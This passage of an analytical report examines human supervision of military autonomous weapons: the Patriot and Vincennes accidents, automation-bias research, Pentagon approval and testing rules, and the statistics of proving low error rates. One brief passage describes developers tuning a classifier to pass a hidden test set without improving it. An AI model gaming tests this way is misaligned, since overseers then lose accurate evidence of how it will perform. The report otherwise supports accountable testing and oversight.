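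Patriot's record shows that a system can perform well against enemy missiles and still be dangerous to friendly aircraft. The Defense Science Board found that Patriot engaged all nine of the Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened its defended areas, with eight successes and one probable success. During the same 30 days, coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. Hawley counts 11 Patriot engagements in total, 2 of which hit friendly aircraft. That is about one friendly aircraft shot down for every 20,000 sorties, but 18 percent of all engagements. Because there were so few enemy missiles among so many friendly flights, even a very rare mistake made up a large share of what Patriot fired at.

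Cummings could cite the Patriot cases in support of her premise, but the Defense Science Board looked at the same events and called for more operator involvement and control, with new software, displays and training to make this possible. It found that Patriot's largely automatic procedures, designed for heavy missile attacks, were poorly suited to the war.

Hawley is less hopeful because he thinks people are very poor at watching an automated system for long periods and then stepping in at the right moment. An Army general who wrote to Hawley's laboratory after the accidents described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic." Hawley also warns that a poorly trained crew makes an automated system fully automatic in practice, even if the rules require human control.

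After the second shootdown, the Air Force, which has operational control of Patriot units, tightened that control by forbidding them to fire without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Ballistic missiles often arrive too fast for anyone to obtain that permission. Hawley writes that the decision effectively removed Patriot from combat, and that luckily the Iraqis fired no more missiles.

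### The Vincennes

In the Patriot accidents people accepted the computer's errors, but the crew of the cruiser USS Vincennes misread largely correct data. On 3 July 1988 the ship shot down Iran Air Flight 655, an Airbus that had just taken off from Bandar Abbas in Iran, and killed all 290 people aboard. The Vincennes carried Aegis, the US Navy's system for tracking and engaging aircraft. According to the Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988), data tapes recovered from the ship showed the airliner climbing continuously until the missiles hit it, although several of the crew had reported that it was descending.

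The first error was misidentifying the aircraft. A sailor challenged it electronically shortly after it took off and received a code that the ship's intelligence linked to Iranian F-14 fighters. The airliner was sending only a civilian code, but a military aircraft on the ground at Bandar Abbas could have sent the reply. The sailor's equipment picked up replies from a set distance from the ship, which he had to adjust by hand as an aircraft approached, and he left it set to Bandar Abbas for almost 90 seconds. He announced an F-14, and hardly anyone questioned it.

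The second error concerned altitude. In the last minute before the launch, a petty officer convinced that the aircraft was an F-14 began reporting that it was descending. Navy medical specialists suggested that stress had led him to unknowingly distort the data to fit the attack he expected, which they called "scenario fulfillment". The airliner was at about 13,000 feet when the ship fired, but several of the crew remembered about 7,800 feet. Investigators matched one of these memories to the aircraft's altitude as it fell, half a minute after the missile struck.

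Captain Rogers, who commanded the ship, decided to fire about 3 minutes and 40 seconds after he first heard of the aircraft. He was also fighting Iranian gunboats, one of his guns had jammed, and equipment was falling around the control room as the ship heeled in hard turns. He relied on an experienced officer to assess the air threat. General George Crist, who headed US forces in the region, wrote in his review that this officer could have seen the aircraft's true altitude by looking at his console.

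The investigators wrote that Rogers might not have fired if he had used only the data from Aegis. This is the best evidence in the case for taking people out of the decision, but Admiral William Crowe, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, doubted that the crew would have acted differently without the false F-14 report. He pointed out that Aegis could not identify types of aircraft and that nobody had ever claimed it could. The track would have remained an "unidentified assumed hostile" that was heading for the ship and not answering warnings. Crowe also thought the altitude settled little, since an aircraft at 13,000 feet could still have attacked. A computer programmed with the same assumptions might well have fired too.

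Other people read the same track correctly. The captain of a nearby frigate, USS Sides, judged the aircraft no threat after considering how close it would come to his ship, what an F-14 could do against ships, the lack of radar emissions and what earlier flights had done. He noted an altitude of 11,000 feet and turned his attention to another aircraft. Members of his crew were shouting that it might be a commercial flight. An officer on the Vincennes also called out "possible COMAIR" (commercial aircraft), and Rogers raised his hand to acknowledge it. The frigate's captain had an easier judgement to make because the aircraft was not heading for his ship, but his assessment shows that people who were not in a gunfight could read the available information correctly.

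Part of the fault lay in how Aegis displayed its data. Crew members had to read altitude as a number on small consoles and work out whether it was rising or falling. Crowe recommended that the Navy consider showing "ascending" or "descending" on the large screens that the captain watched. The Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors* reported that the Pentagon planned to modify the displays and to test operators' psychological readiness for combat.

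Telling crews to trust the machine less would have helped the Patriot crews but not the crew of the Vincennes, who needed to trust theirs more. Operators can judge this correctly only if the information in front of them shows whether to trust the machine in that situation.

### What experiments add

Accident reports cover a few crews in unusually bad circumstances, while experiments can vary one condition at a time, though usually with lower stakes. Cummings studied automation bias in research on an interface for redirecting Tomahawk missiles in flight. When she tested a simple mock-up of a decision aid, she found signs of the bias, and more automation did not necessarily improve operators' performance. In a simulation where one person supervised several drones, Cummings and Mitchell found that operators' ways of thinking held up fairly well as the computer gave them more support, at least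 while their workload was low.

These were studies of particular interfaces. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, studied who is most prone to automation bias. They gave a representative sample of 9,000 adults in nine countries an identification task in a national security setting, with advice from either a human or an AI system. They varied the difficulty of the task and how competent the adviser was said to be, and registered their hypotheses in advance.

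People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it, those with a little more knowledge relied on it too much, and the bias levelled off among those with the most knowledge. This suggests that a short course on AI could leave an officer worse prepared than no course, because it may give them confidence in the system without teaching them where it fails.

However, the experiment sampled members of the public rather than trained crews, and none of them faced an incoming missile. It also measured experience as general knowledge of AI, whereas Patriot crews had spent months watching one system appear to work. Hawley believes that long success of this kind makes operators complacent.

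Recent writing has changed the argument more than the evidence. Horowitz (2026), in an article on nuclear stability, expects automation bias to become less likely as people gain knowledge and experience of AI systems. This forecast fits the top end of the curve in his experiment but adds no new measurement. *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, an essay for the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House, argues that the main danger of military AI is people's over-reliance on it, not the technology. The Tornado case fits that view only partly, because the crew over-relied on Patriot but the criteria programmed into it were also far too broad.

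In 2024, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone published a meta-analysis of non-military experiments that compared people, AI systems and the two combined. On average, the combination did worse than whichever was better alone. When people were better than the AI, adding the AI tended to help, but when the AI was better, adding people tended to make the results worse. The experiments measured performance on the task, not whether a person could catch a rare catastrophic mistake, which is the main reason to have someone supervise a weapon.

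### Lavender

Air-defence crews have little time because missiles are fast. In other settings, people can be short of time because their superiors want more targets.

In April 2024 the Israeli magazine +972 and its Hebrew partner Local Call published six anonymous intelligence officers' accounts of a system called Lavender. The officers said it had marked tens of thousands of people in Gaza as suspected militants, and that early in the war they had treated its output almost as an order. One said he spent about 20 seconds on each target before approving it, mainly to confirm that the person was a man. According to the report, the officers knew the system was wrong in about 10 percent of cases. The Israeli army denied this, saying that it used no AI system to identify militants, that Lavender was a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and that analysts had to examine each target independently.

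Outsiders cannot determine which account is right. On either account, Lavender is a decision-support system rather than an autonomous weapon system, because people decide whether to attack and people fire the weapons. But the officers' account, if accurate, matters for this debate because it describes people who nominally approved every target and contributed almost nothing. They could have been given an hour instead of 20 seconds, since no incoming missile forced them to decide that quickly.

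### When supervision works

Accident inquiries are a biased sample of how operators perform. Investigators reconstruct attacks that killed the wrong people, and hardly anyone writes a report on an attack that a sceptical operator stopped. Nobody can therefore use the Patriot and Vincennes cases to calculate how often operators veto attacks.

The best-known refusal came on 26 September 1983, when a Soviet early-warning system, rather than an autonomous weapon, reported that the United States had launched a handful of missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly told his superiors that it was a false alarm. He had no authority to launch anything, so to say that he alone prevented a war exaggerates his role, but his case still contrasts usefully with the Tornado. Petrov could check ground radars, which showed no missiles. He knew that the satellite system was new and might be faulty,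 and he expected a real attack to involve far more than a handful of missiles.

The Patriot crew had none of this. A separate source of information would probably have helped them most, because operators who see only the machine's conclusion must follow or override it without being able to check it. The British board thought that with a better picture of the surrounding airspace, the crew would have been more likely to recognise a friendly aircraft with a broken IFF.

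More time helps only if the operator can use it to learn something. Waiting would probably have saved the Tornado because its path was about to change. Rogers held his fire until the airliner was well within 15 nautical miles, and the investigators praised his restraint, but the extra time brought him only false reports. Crowe noted that Aegis's long-range radar normally gives a crew more time, but that a ship close to an airfield loses much of this advantage. The decision about where to send the ship had therefore greatly reduced the time Rogers would have, even before the aircraft took off.

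Operators of most of these systems have formal authority to refuse, but whether they use it depends on what their organisation has taught them to expect. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, from CSET, a think tank at Georgetown University, compares the Army's Patriot with the Navy's Aegis under organisational policies and procedures. This placement makes sense because operators trained for months to trust a system will seldom press the abort button, even when it works.

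Hawley mainly recommends better training, with difficult cases that teach crews when to trust the system, instead of the rote drills that the Army's inquiry criticised. He points to aircraft carrier decks and air traffic control as places where people stay alert to rare failures, though he warns that this alertness is hard to maintain even there. The Army changed its training after 2003 and now teaches crews to question Patriot's classifications. But it did not lengthen the training substantially, and crews still move on before they have mastered the job.

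Workload limits how well operators can control weapons, and training can't remove that limit. Rogers was commanding a surface battle while he judged an air threat. Hawley accepts that operators who insisted on approving each shot could be overwhelmed in a mass ballistic missile attack, and that a largely automatic defence is then the prudent choice. Cummings is right about this kind of attack, but her premise is much harder to apply to a strike planned over several days or to an approval at a desk.

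Most of this is therefore evidence against badly designed control. The Army gave the Patriot crew a misleading symbol, a redundant check, no wider picture of the airspace, instructions to trust the computer, and a minute to notice that something was wrong. Removing the crew would not have saved the Tornado, because the computer had already classified it as a missile. The people on the Vincennes made things worse, but better displays and a second officer who checked the altitude would have given them a fair chance to notice their mistake.

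Better design has not yet solved the problem. Hawley reports that mistakes like those of the war still occurred in tests of Patriot's software upgrades after 2003, especially when operators met unscripted situations that they had not trained for. He calls the software "brittle" because it fails in unfamiliar conditions, and he uses the same word for crews who have only learned drills.

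## How weapons are tested and approved before use

Operational tests had exposed some of Patriot's faults before 2003, but the Army went to war without correcting them. The effect of testing therefore depends on who has to act on the results. The main rules for US weapons with autonomous functions are in the Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). Suppose the US Army wants its own version of the radar-hunting Harpy. Before diving, this hypothetical weapon would use a camera and an image classifier (software trained to recognise objects in pictures) to confirm that it has found an air-defence radar.

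### Permission to build it

The Army must first decide whether the weapon is autonomous, because that determines who approves it. Under the directive, a weapon is semi-autonomous only if an operator selects the individual targets or the specific group it will attack, such as a particular formation of tanks. A type of target does not count as a specific group. The radar hunter is therefore autonomous, because its operator orders it to attack any radar of a certain model and the weapon selects which ones. An ordinary homing missile still counts as semi-autonomous if its crew use tactics that make the seeker likely to detect only the targets they chose.

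Most autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development. The main exemption is for weapons that defend bases, ships or vehicles against sudden or massed attacks, if an operator supervises them and they target equipment rather than people. Patriot in automatic mode and Aegis seem to qualify. If so, the kinds of weapon involved in the best-documented accidents need no senior review, though the testing rules still apply to them.

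The radar hunter is not exempt, so it must be approved by the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's second most senior military officer. They review a design and a set of plans, because the weapon is not yet finished. They check that the design accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets, that the Army has a plan for testing, and that lawyers have done a preliminary legal review. A working group of staff from across the department prepares the file. Michael Horowitz, Scharre's co-author and a Pentagon official when the directive came out, told Breaking Defense (2023) that the group assembles the information but the senior reviewers make the decision.

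The officials must also check that the design lets commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Arms Control Association noted that the department did not explain this phrase in either the original 2012 directive or the 2023 version, and Human Rights Watch (2023) called this a missed opportunity. The vagueness is useful because a ship's missile defence and a munition that searches for targets on its own need different arrangements, but it also gives the reviewers great freedom. They could decide that a commander exercises enough judgement by choosing the radar-hunting munition's search area and launch time, or they could require an operator who can call it back. The text allows either decision.

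The limits on time and area are more concrete than the requirement for an "appropriate" level of judgement, which no trial can verify until someone defines "appropriate". A weapon must complete its attacks within a period and an area consistent with what the commander and operator intend. If it cannot, it must break off or ask the operator for further input. The Army's engineers could meet this requirement by making the munition ditch itself at the edge of its search area, which testers can check.

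### Testing the classifier, then the crew

Developmental tests take place while engineers are still building the weapon, and show whether it works as designed. The programme manager, who runs the Army's purchase, organises much of this testing with the manufacturer. The under secretary for research and engineering must approve the test strategy for the largest programmes. For other programmes under oversight, the under secretary's staff analyse the data independently and advise the official who decides whether the programme may continue. That official can overrule them.

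According to CSIAC (2025), a Pentagon information centre, the US Department of Defense's instructions and manuals set out what testers must do, and its guidebooks explain how. The guidebooks include the *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (Department of Defense, 2025) and a companion on autonomous systems (Department of Defense, 2025). The binding rules on operational testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems are in *DoD Manual 5000.101* (Department of Defense, 2024), which took effect in December 2024.

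Much of the manual concerns data. The radar hunter's developers would train the classifier on one set of pictures and tune it on another. They would share a test set with the testers so that both sides measured the same thing. The testers would also keep an independent set that the developers never see. It can't contain any picture from the other sets, and it must include both familiar and unfamiliar examples. The unfamiliar ones might be a radar under camouflage netting, a weather radar at an airport, or an overturned truck. If the developers saw this set, they could tune the classifier to pass the test without making it any better in the field.

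The Army's operational test agency runs operational tests to see whether the weapon is useful and safe in the hands of the soldiers who will use it. Under the manual, testers evaluate whether users can predict and interpret what the system does, including when it leaves the conditions it was built for, and whether they notice unexpected behaviour and react in time to prevent harm. Cybersecurity tests must also include representative users. According to the Department of Defense's *DoD Instruction 5000.89, Test and Evaluation* (2023), these may include maintainers and help-desk staff as well as operators. Testers also attack the software in other tests, for example by corrupting its training data or disguising an object so that the classifier misidentifies it.

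A thorough test of this kind could have caught the Tornado problem. Testers could have shown Patriot crews a false missile symbol, with no IFF reply and no link to headquarters, and measured the veto rate, meaning the share of crews that held their fire. A good operational test measures operator control as well as the machine, and gives the force a reason to redesign that control if it fails. For a radar-hunting weapon that nobody can recall after launch, testers would have to measure something else, such as how often crews correctly refuse to launch it near shipping.

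The Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation approves the operational test plans for major programmes and any others on the director's oversight list. For weapons on that list, only the director can approve exceptions to the manual.

The manual focuses on supervised learning, in which developers train software on labelled examples. It excludes reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error, and generative AI until test procedures for them mature. The exclusion supports Cummings's view that nobody can yet certify generative AI, but it is not the ban she wants. The directive would still require rigorous testing of a weapon that used either kind of software, and testers would have to work out for themselves what rigorous testing involved.

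### Permission to field it, and to change it

Before the Army can field the radar hunter, three officials must approve it again, with the under secretary for acquisition replacing the under secretary for research. They now have evidence from trials, and must verify that the tests covered realistic conditions, including an enemy's attempts to defeat the weapon, and that engineers can reprogram it quickly if it behaves in unintended ways. They also check the training, the displays, the plan for monitoring the weapon in service and the final legal review. Separately, the Army must certify that its operators have the training to exercise appropriate judgement.

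This approval comes closest to certification in the full sense, but it has no pass mark. Tests must give "sufficient confidence", and the directive defines minimising failures as reducing the risk of unintended attacks to acceptable levels while still achieving the mission. The under secretary for research is responsible for overseeing the creation of minimum thresholds for risk and reliability, but the directive contains none. Nor does it include Cummings's better-than-human standard. Reviewers could approve a radar hunter that made more mistakes than pilots if they thought the mission justified it. (How many trials it takes to establish an error rate is a separate problem.)

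The rules continue to apply after fielding. Suppose a software update lets several of the munitions share a target. This adds a new operating state to existing ones such as searching and diving, and the test office can order extra tests of the new state. If the update changes how the weapon moves between states, testers may have to repeat operational tests on the whole system. The Army also needs new senior approvals if the algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or likely enemy countermeasures "substantially differ" from those already approved. A move from open desert to a busy port should qualify, but the Army initially decides what is substantial, and it can choose whether to ask the working group for advice.

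Monitoring may be weak in practice. In October 2026 GAO published a review of ten Pentagon AI projects, including both weapons and other tools. According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), three of the ten officials who answered GAO's survey did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their projects after deployment. Four said that their requirements did not match the department's principles for responsible AI. Some projects were at an early stage, and the review covered only ten of more than 300. But the division that teaches those principles had filled only three of its ten authorised posts by February.

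In cases of urgent military need, the deputy secretary of defence can waive both rounds of senior approval if the vice chairman or any one of the three under secretaries asks. The waiver does not cover the directive's section on testing, so the Army would still have to test the radar hunter. But it would remove the reviews in which officials outside the Army judge whether the results are good enough.

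Outsiders cannot tell how strict the reviewers are. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reported that officials did not discuss which weapons had gone through review, or when. The reviewers may have rejected several weapons or none. Congress has since enacted a provision headed "Notification of waivers under Department of Defense Directive 3000.09", which AGORA, a database of AI legislation, lists as *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*.

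### The overdue update

The 2023 directive may soon be replaced. On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which gave the defence secretary 90 days, until early September, to issue an update and ordered annual reviews after that. As of the start of December, the 2023 text still appears to be the latest public version.

The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026), thought the order could signal a major change in policy on autonomous weapons. The White House's summary, *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026), combines faster adoption of AI with an assurance that fielded systems will be "robust, steerable, controllable". The Pentagon's targeting doctrine suggests which way the update might go. Officials revised that doctrine in April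 to envisage systems in which AI starts an action and people monitor it, according to *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report published by NDTV. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions.

Some analysts want the update to cover more systems. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that software that combines sensor data and selects targets should itself count as a weapon system. The 2023 directive does not apply to systems that are not weapons. If an officer spends 20 seconds approving a target suggested by software like Lavender, and a guided missile then hits it, the missile is semi-autonomous and needs no senior review. The software may not need one either. The department's testing manual would cover it as an AI-enabled system, but the three officials would never have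 to ask whether those 20 seconds allow an appropriate level of judgement. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, also favours updating the definitions, but not rewriting them completely.

### Who signs the certificate

Civil aviation divides these roles differently. In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration certifies airliners, and neither the company that builds one nor the airline that buys it can do so. The separation is imperfect, because the agency lets manufacturers' employees do much of the checking on its behalf. It certified Boeing's 737 MAX without fully understanding how the flight-control software could push the nose down because of one faulty sensor, and two crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people. Because regulators did not need the aircraft themselves, they were then able to ground it, for 20 months in the United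 States.

No regulator of that kind reviews the radar hunter. The Army wants the weapon, and its own test agency runs the operational trials. The manual makes the programme manager, whose job is to deliver the weapon, responsible for completing the required certifications. The manager may mostly be collecting signatures from safety specialists and lawyers, but they typically work for the buyer too. One of the three officials who approve fielding oversees the department's purchases.

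Governments have two good reasons not to give weapon approval to a civilian agency. The first is secrecy, because a radar-hunting weapon's target list and weaknesses are secret, and realistic tests depend on intelligence about enemy equipment. The second is that delaying an airliner costs companies money, but delaying a weapon may leave soldiers without protection, and governments want someone responsible for the war to weigh that risk. Neither reason explains why the people checking a weapon should answer to the people buying it.

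Britain's military aircraft are regulated by the Military Aviation Authority, which is part of the Ministry of Defence but separate from the people who buy and fly the aircraft. The government set it up after Charles Haddon-Cave's official review, published in 2009, of a fire on a Nimrod patrol aircraft that killed 14 people over Afghanistan in 2006. The review found that the safety assessment meant to catch such dangers had been botched.

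The British Ministry of Defence's policy on dependable AI, JSP 936, dates from November 2024 and applies to AI across defence, so it covers decision-support software that the American directive leaves out. Teams must manage the risks of an AI system throughout its life, and the ministry's main branches appoint senior officers who are accountable for its responsible use. But those officers belong to the organisations that want the systems. Britain has an independent military regulator to check whether a drone can fly safely, but no counterpart dedicated to checking whether its software picks the right targets.

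### The test office

The closest thing the United States has to an independent checker is the Pentagon's operational test office. According to the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2025), Congress created it more than 40 years ago over concerns that the armed services were not testing weapons adequately and that Congress was not getting the information it needed. The office is inside the Pentagon but outside the services. Its director evaluates whether testing has been rigorous and can reject a test plan, but is not one of the officials who approve autonomous weapons under the directive.

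On 27 May 2025 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, cut the office's staff by more than half. His memo, the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025), cited an internal review that had found redundant and non-essential functions that slowed the delivery of weapons. A defence official told DefenseScoop that the office had 82 civilian and 12 military staff before the cut. Hegseth limited it to 30 civilians and 15 military. Bloomberg Government's *Hegseth Cuts Staff at Pentagon’s Independent Test Office* (2025) reported his claim that this would save $300 million a year. Breaking Defense (2025) reported that he appointed Carroll Quade, then the Navy's deputy for testing, to run the office temporarily.

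Hegseth kept the functions that the law requires, which is the best argument that the cut did little harm, but it is unclear whether 45 people can perform them. GAO found in a separate review that the changes had reduced the office's capacity to oversee tests of 173 weapon systems. Spread evenly, that is nearly six systems for each civilian, compared with about two before the cut. The true load on specialists is higher because some of the staff are administrators. The watchdog group POGO reports in *Cuts to DOT&E Weapons Testing Put Troops at Risk* that Hegseth also ended the office's authority to hire contractors, who had filled gaps in its expertise. This loss may matter as much as the staff cut because AI testing needs scarce specialists.

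The timing was awkward for autonomous weapons because the same office had issued the manual less than six months earlier. The manual requires independent data, human-machine trials and testing that continues after fielding. Some of the office's duties, such as setting standards for the data that programmes collect once a weapon is in service, come from the directive, so a leadership that wants to keep only what statute requires could treat them as optional.

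Warren called on Hegseth to reverse the decision, which she said would lead to service members' deaths. In October 2025 she and Representative Donald Norcross called the cut "dangerous", according to Bloomberg Government's *Hegseth Pressed by Democrats Over Cuts to Pentagon Test Office* (2025). Their warning is plausible, but no published case yet links the cut to a weapon that failed in combat. Patriot's uncorrected faults suggest that staff numbers are only part of the problem.

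### The case for speed

Officials make their strongest case for faster approval when the weapons are defences against drones. Hegseth signed a memo on these systems on 28 September 2026, summarised in ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. Under the memo, commanders should weigh the risk of delay as well as the risk of using a system. If early tests point to low or manageable risk, approvers will grant interim or time-limited permission while staff complete the remaining documentation. Each service must use another's test results for the same system and may not repeat a safety review unless something important has changed. Lawyers should finish a weapon review within ten days of receiving the information they need. In *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits*, Vincent (2026) quoted a spokesperson for the counter-drone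 task force who rejected "a slow-moving bureaucracy when faced with a fast-moving threat". Hegseth issued a corrected copy of the memo in November, as Vincent (2026) reported in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*.

Delaying a weapon can lead to deaths. If drones kill two soldiers a month at a base and a new defence would stop half of the attacks, each extra month of testing means one more death, and testers should be able to say what that month will achieve. Some delay also comes only from duplicated work. Under the memo, a delivered system counts as a success only once people have the training and permissions to use it lawfully and safely, which is close to what Hawley asked for after the Patriot accidents.

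Testers can save time without giving up evidence. CNAS (2025) recommended adapting test-range safety rules for uncrewed systems, because their failures during trials endanger human lives in a different way from those of crewed systems. Less restrictive rules could allow more trials in the same period. CNAS also cautioned that technical scores may not correspond directly to performance in operations, so a good laboratory result is a poor reason to skip trials with crews.

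The memo's other shortcuts carry more risk. Shared test results save time only if the conditions match, and a defence that performed well at a desert base might encounter civilian aircraft near a city. Interim approvals let soldiers use a weapon before the evidence on it is complete. The incentives also favour approval. An official who rejects a request must sign an explanation and send it to the task force. If an official doesn't answer within 30 days, the requester must notify the secretary's front office. These rules should discourage needless obstruction, but they may also discourage a tester with real doubts and incomplete data from objecting.

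The department is now reorganising who tests autonomous weapons. On 30 September 2026 Hegseth created Project Agincourt to prepare a new Autonomous Warfare Command by October 2027, and its leaders have since set near-term deadlines, Vincent (2026) reported in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*. According to National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*, the project's central office would handle developmental testing, and a joint task force would handle operational testing, training and deployment. A Senate committee's bill would give a similar command its own budget and authority over operational tests, though Congress may not adopt it. Soldiers who will depend on a weapon have good reason to test it honestly, but a command created to field autonomous weapons also has a reason to pass them.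 The test office that would check the command's work has half the staff it had in early 2025.

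## What test results can and cannot prove

The Pentagon's directive requires tests that give "sufficient confidence" in an autonomous weapon, but it does not specify how much confidence is sufficient. Once officials choose a figure, they can use simple statistics to calculate how many trials are needed. For rare mistakes, that can easily exceed the number of test flights a programme can afford.

### Counting faultless trials

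Suppose the Army wants to show, with 95 percent confidence, that its radar-hunting munition makes fewer than 1 wrongful engagement in 1,000. The simplest test is a series of trials that the weapon must complete without a single mistake. A weapon that errs, on average, exactly once in 1,000 engagements has a 0.999 chance of getting any one trial right and a 0.999^n chance of getting n independent trials right. The series has to be long enough that this weapon would pass at most 5 percent of the time:

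0.999^n ≤ 0.05

To show with 95% confidence that its error rate is below 1 in 1,000, a weapon needs 2,995 trials without error (log 0.05 / log 0.999 = 2,994.2, rounded up). A rule of thumb is to divide 3 by the error rate to be ruled out, so about 300 faultless trials rule out a rate of 1 in 100. Thirty faultless trials, which is a lot of live firings for an expensive munition, rule out only rates above about 1 in 10.

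The 95 percent figure means that a weapon with an error rate of 1 in 1,000 engagements or higher will fail the test at least 95 percent of the time. It is not the probability that the tested weapon is good enough, which also depends on what the testers had reason to believe about the weapon beforehand.

A weapon that exceeds the Army's requirement can still fail the test. One that errs once in 2,000 engagements, half the error rate the Army allows, has only a 22 percent chance of completing 2,995 trials without a mistake. Even a weapon with a tenth of the allowed error rate fails about a quarter of the time. Testers can allow one mistake, but they then need about 4,740 trials to support the same claim.

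The trials also have to be independent, which is hard to arrange. If the Army flies the munition 100 times past the same radar on the same clear morning, it learns little more than it did from the first few flights. If the site largely determines whether the classifier goes wrong, 3,000 passes over 30 sites may count as closer to 30 independent trials than 3,000. Testers can save money by mounting the seeker on an ordinary aircraft and flying it past radars without a warhead, but this leaves out the dive in the last seconds of the attack.

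Tests are much better at finding faults than at proving that none remain. In 2003 Patriot shot down roughly one friendly aircraft for every 20,000 coalition sorties. To show with 95 percent confidence that a battery would do better than that, testers would need about 60,000 friendly flights past its radar without a mistake, well above the 41,000 sorties the coalition flew. But a tester who suspected that Patriot's criteria for anti-radiation missiles were too loose might have exposed the problem in a handful of flights by having an aircraft descend towards its airfield with its IFF switched off.

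### Comparing the weapon with people

Cummings wants weapons to beat human odds. This takes more trials still, because testers have to measure two error rates instead of one. Say that crews attack the wrong object in 1 percent of engagements and the weapon does so in 0.5 percent. Under the usual conventions (a two-sided test at the 5 percent level, with an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference if it is real), each group needs approximately this many engagements:

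n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [0.01 × 0.99 + 0.005 × 0.995] / (0.01 − 0.005)²

Showing that a weapon with a true mistake rate of 0.5 percent makes fewer mistakes than crews with a rate of 1 percent would take about 4,700 engagements for each group. In trials of that size, the crews would make about 47 mistakes and the weapon about 23, so the statistical case for preferring the weapon would rest on a difference of about two dozen mistakes. If the weapon's true rate were 0.8 percent, each group would need about 35,000 engagements.

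Testers who already knew the human rate exactly could leave out the crews and test the weapon alone, in only about 2,600 engagements. They rarely know it, and they can't get it from accident reports. They can measure it in a trial, but a crew on a test range knows that nobody is shooting at it and that something is about to happen. It may do far better than a crew in the third week of a quiet watch, or than the crew of the Vincennes during a gunfight.

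Large differences in accuracy are easy to establish. In February 2024 Bloomberg reported that soldiers of the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps identified tanks correctly 84 percent of the time, against about 60 percent for Maven, the Pentagon's image-recognition software. A little over 50 pictures each would normally be enough to detect a gap of that size. But a force considering removing its operators will be comparing a good crew with a good weapon, both of which seldom make mistakes, so the difference will be harder to detect.

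### The same weapon in a different place

A commander cannot predict from a weapon's error rate alone how many of its attacks will be wrong, even if that rate is precisely measured, because the number also depends on what is in the area. For example, testers might establish beyond doubt that an anti-vehicle weapon attacks 90 percent of the hostile vehicles it encounters and 1 percent of the others. The table gives this weapon's average results in three areas, each containing 1,000 vehicles.

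| Hostile vehicles in the area | Hostile vehicles attacked | Other vehicles attacked | Share of attacks that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 450 | 5 | 99% |
| 50 | 45 | 9.5 | 83% |
| 10 | 9 | 9.9 | 48% |

The same weapon makes almost as many wrongful attacks with 50 hostile vehicles around as with 10, but with 10 it has far fewer proper targets, so more than half of its attacks are wrongful. To keep 83 percent of its attacks correct with only 10 hostile vehicles around, engineers would have to cut the share of non-hostile vehicles it attacks from 1 percent to about 0.2 percent.

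The first row shows how a test can make a weapon look more accurate than it would be in use. Testing with equal numbers of hostile and other vehicles is efficient because it measures both rates well. A manufacturer could truthfully advertise that 99 percent of the weapon's attacks in that test were correct, but a buyer who expected the same result in a city would be badly wrong.

Even if nobody moves the weapon, its own success can end the conditions in which it worked well, because targets become rarer. If it destroys 45 of 50 hostile vehicles on the first day, 5 remain among about 945 vehicles on the second. Assuming that it judges each vehicle afresh, only about a third of its attacks that day will be correct. Patriot faced a similar problem in 2003, when there were very few enemy missiles among thousands of friendly flights. So a certificate should state how common targets must be, as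 well as the terrain and the weather, and a commander needs a reasonable estimate of how common they are before launching the weapon.

### Unfamiliar scenes and deliberate tricks

So far the weapon's two rates have stayed fixed, but in practice they vary too. In *Autonomous Weapons and International Law*, Ford imagines tests in which Harpy tells military from civilian objects 98 percent of the time in dry, sunny weather. He argues that this figure is relevant only to those conditions. Unlike a bullet, a weapon that depends on sensors may behave differently by day and by night.

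Software trained only on pictures of tanks in woodland, Ford explains, may learn that a tank is a tank-like shape with trees around it, and fail to recognise one in a desert. He adds that the software is then working as it should, and that the fault lies in the training. Testers will not notice the fault if their pictures come from the same woodland. The Pentagon's manual requires unfamiliar examples in the independent test set to prevent this, but someone still has to think of them.

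In 2021 Defense One reported that Major General Daniel Simpson of the US Air Force had described an experimental program for recognising missiles. It did well with a sensor that viewed a single missile at a slant. With another sensor, which looked almost straight down at several missiles, it was right only about 25 percent of the time, though its confidence was 90 percent. Engineers can program a weapon to hold fire when its confidence is low, but that precaution doesn't help when the software is wrong with high confidence. Weather can also reduce performance, and according to Bloomberg, Maven's score could fall below 30 percent in snow.

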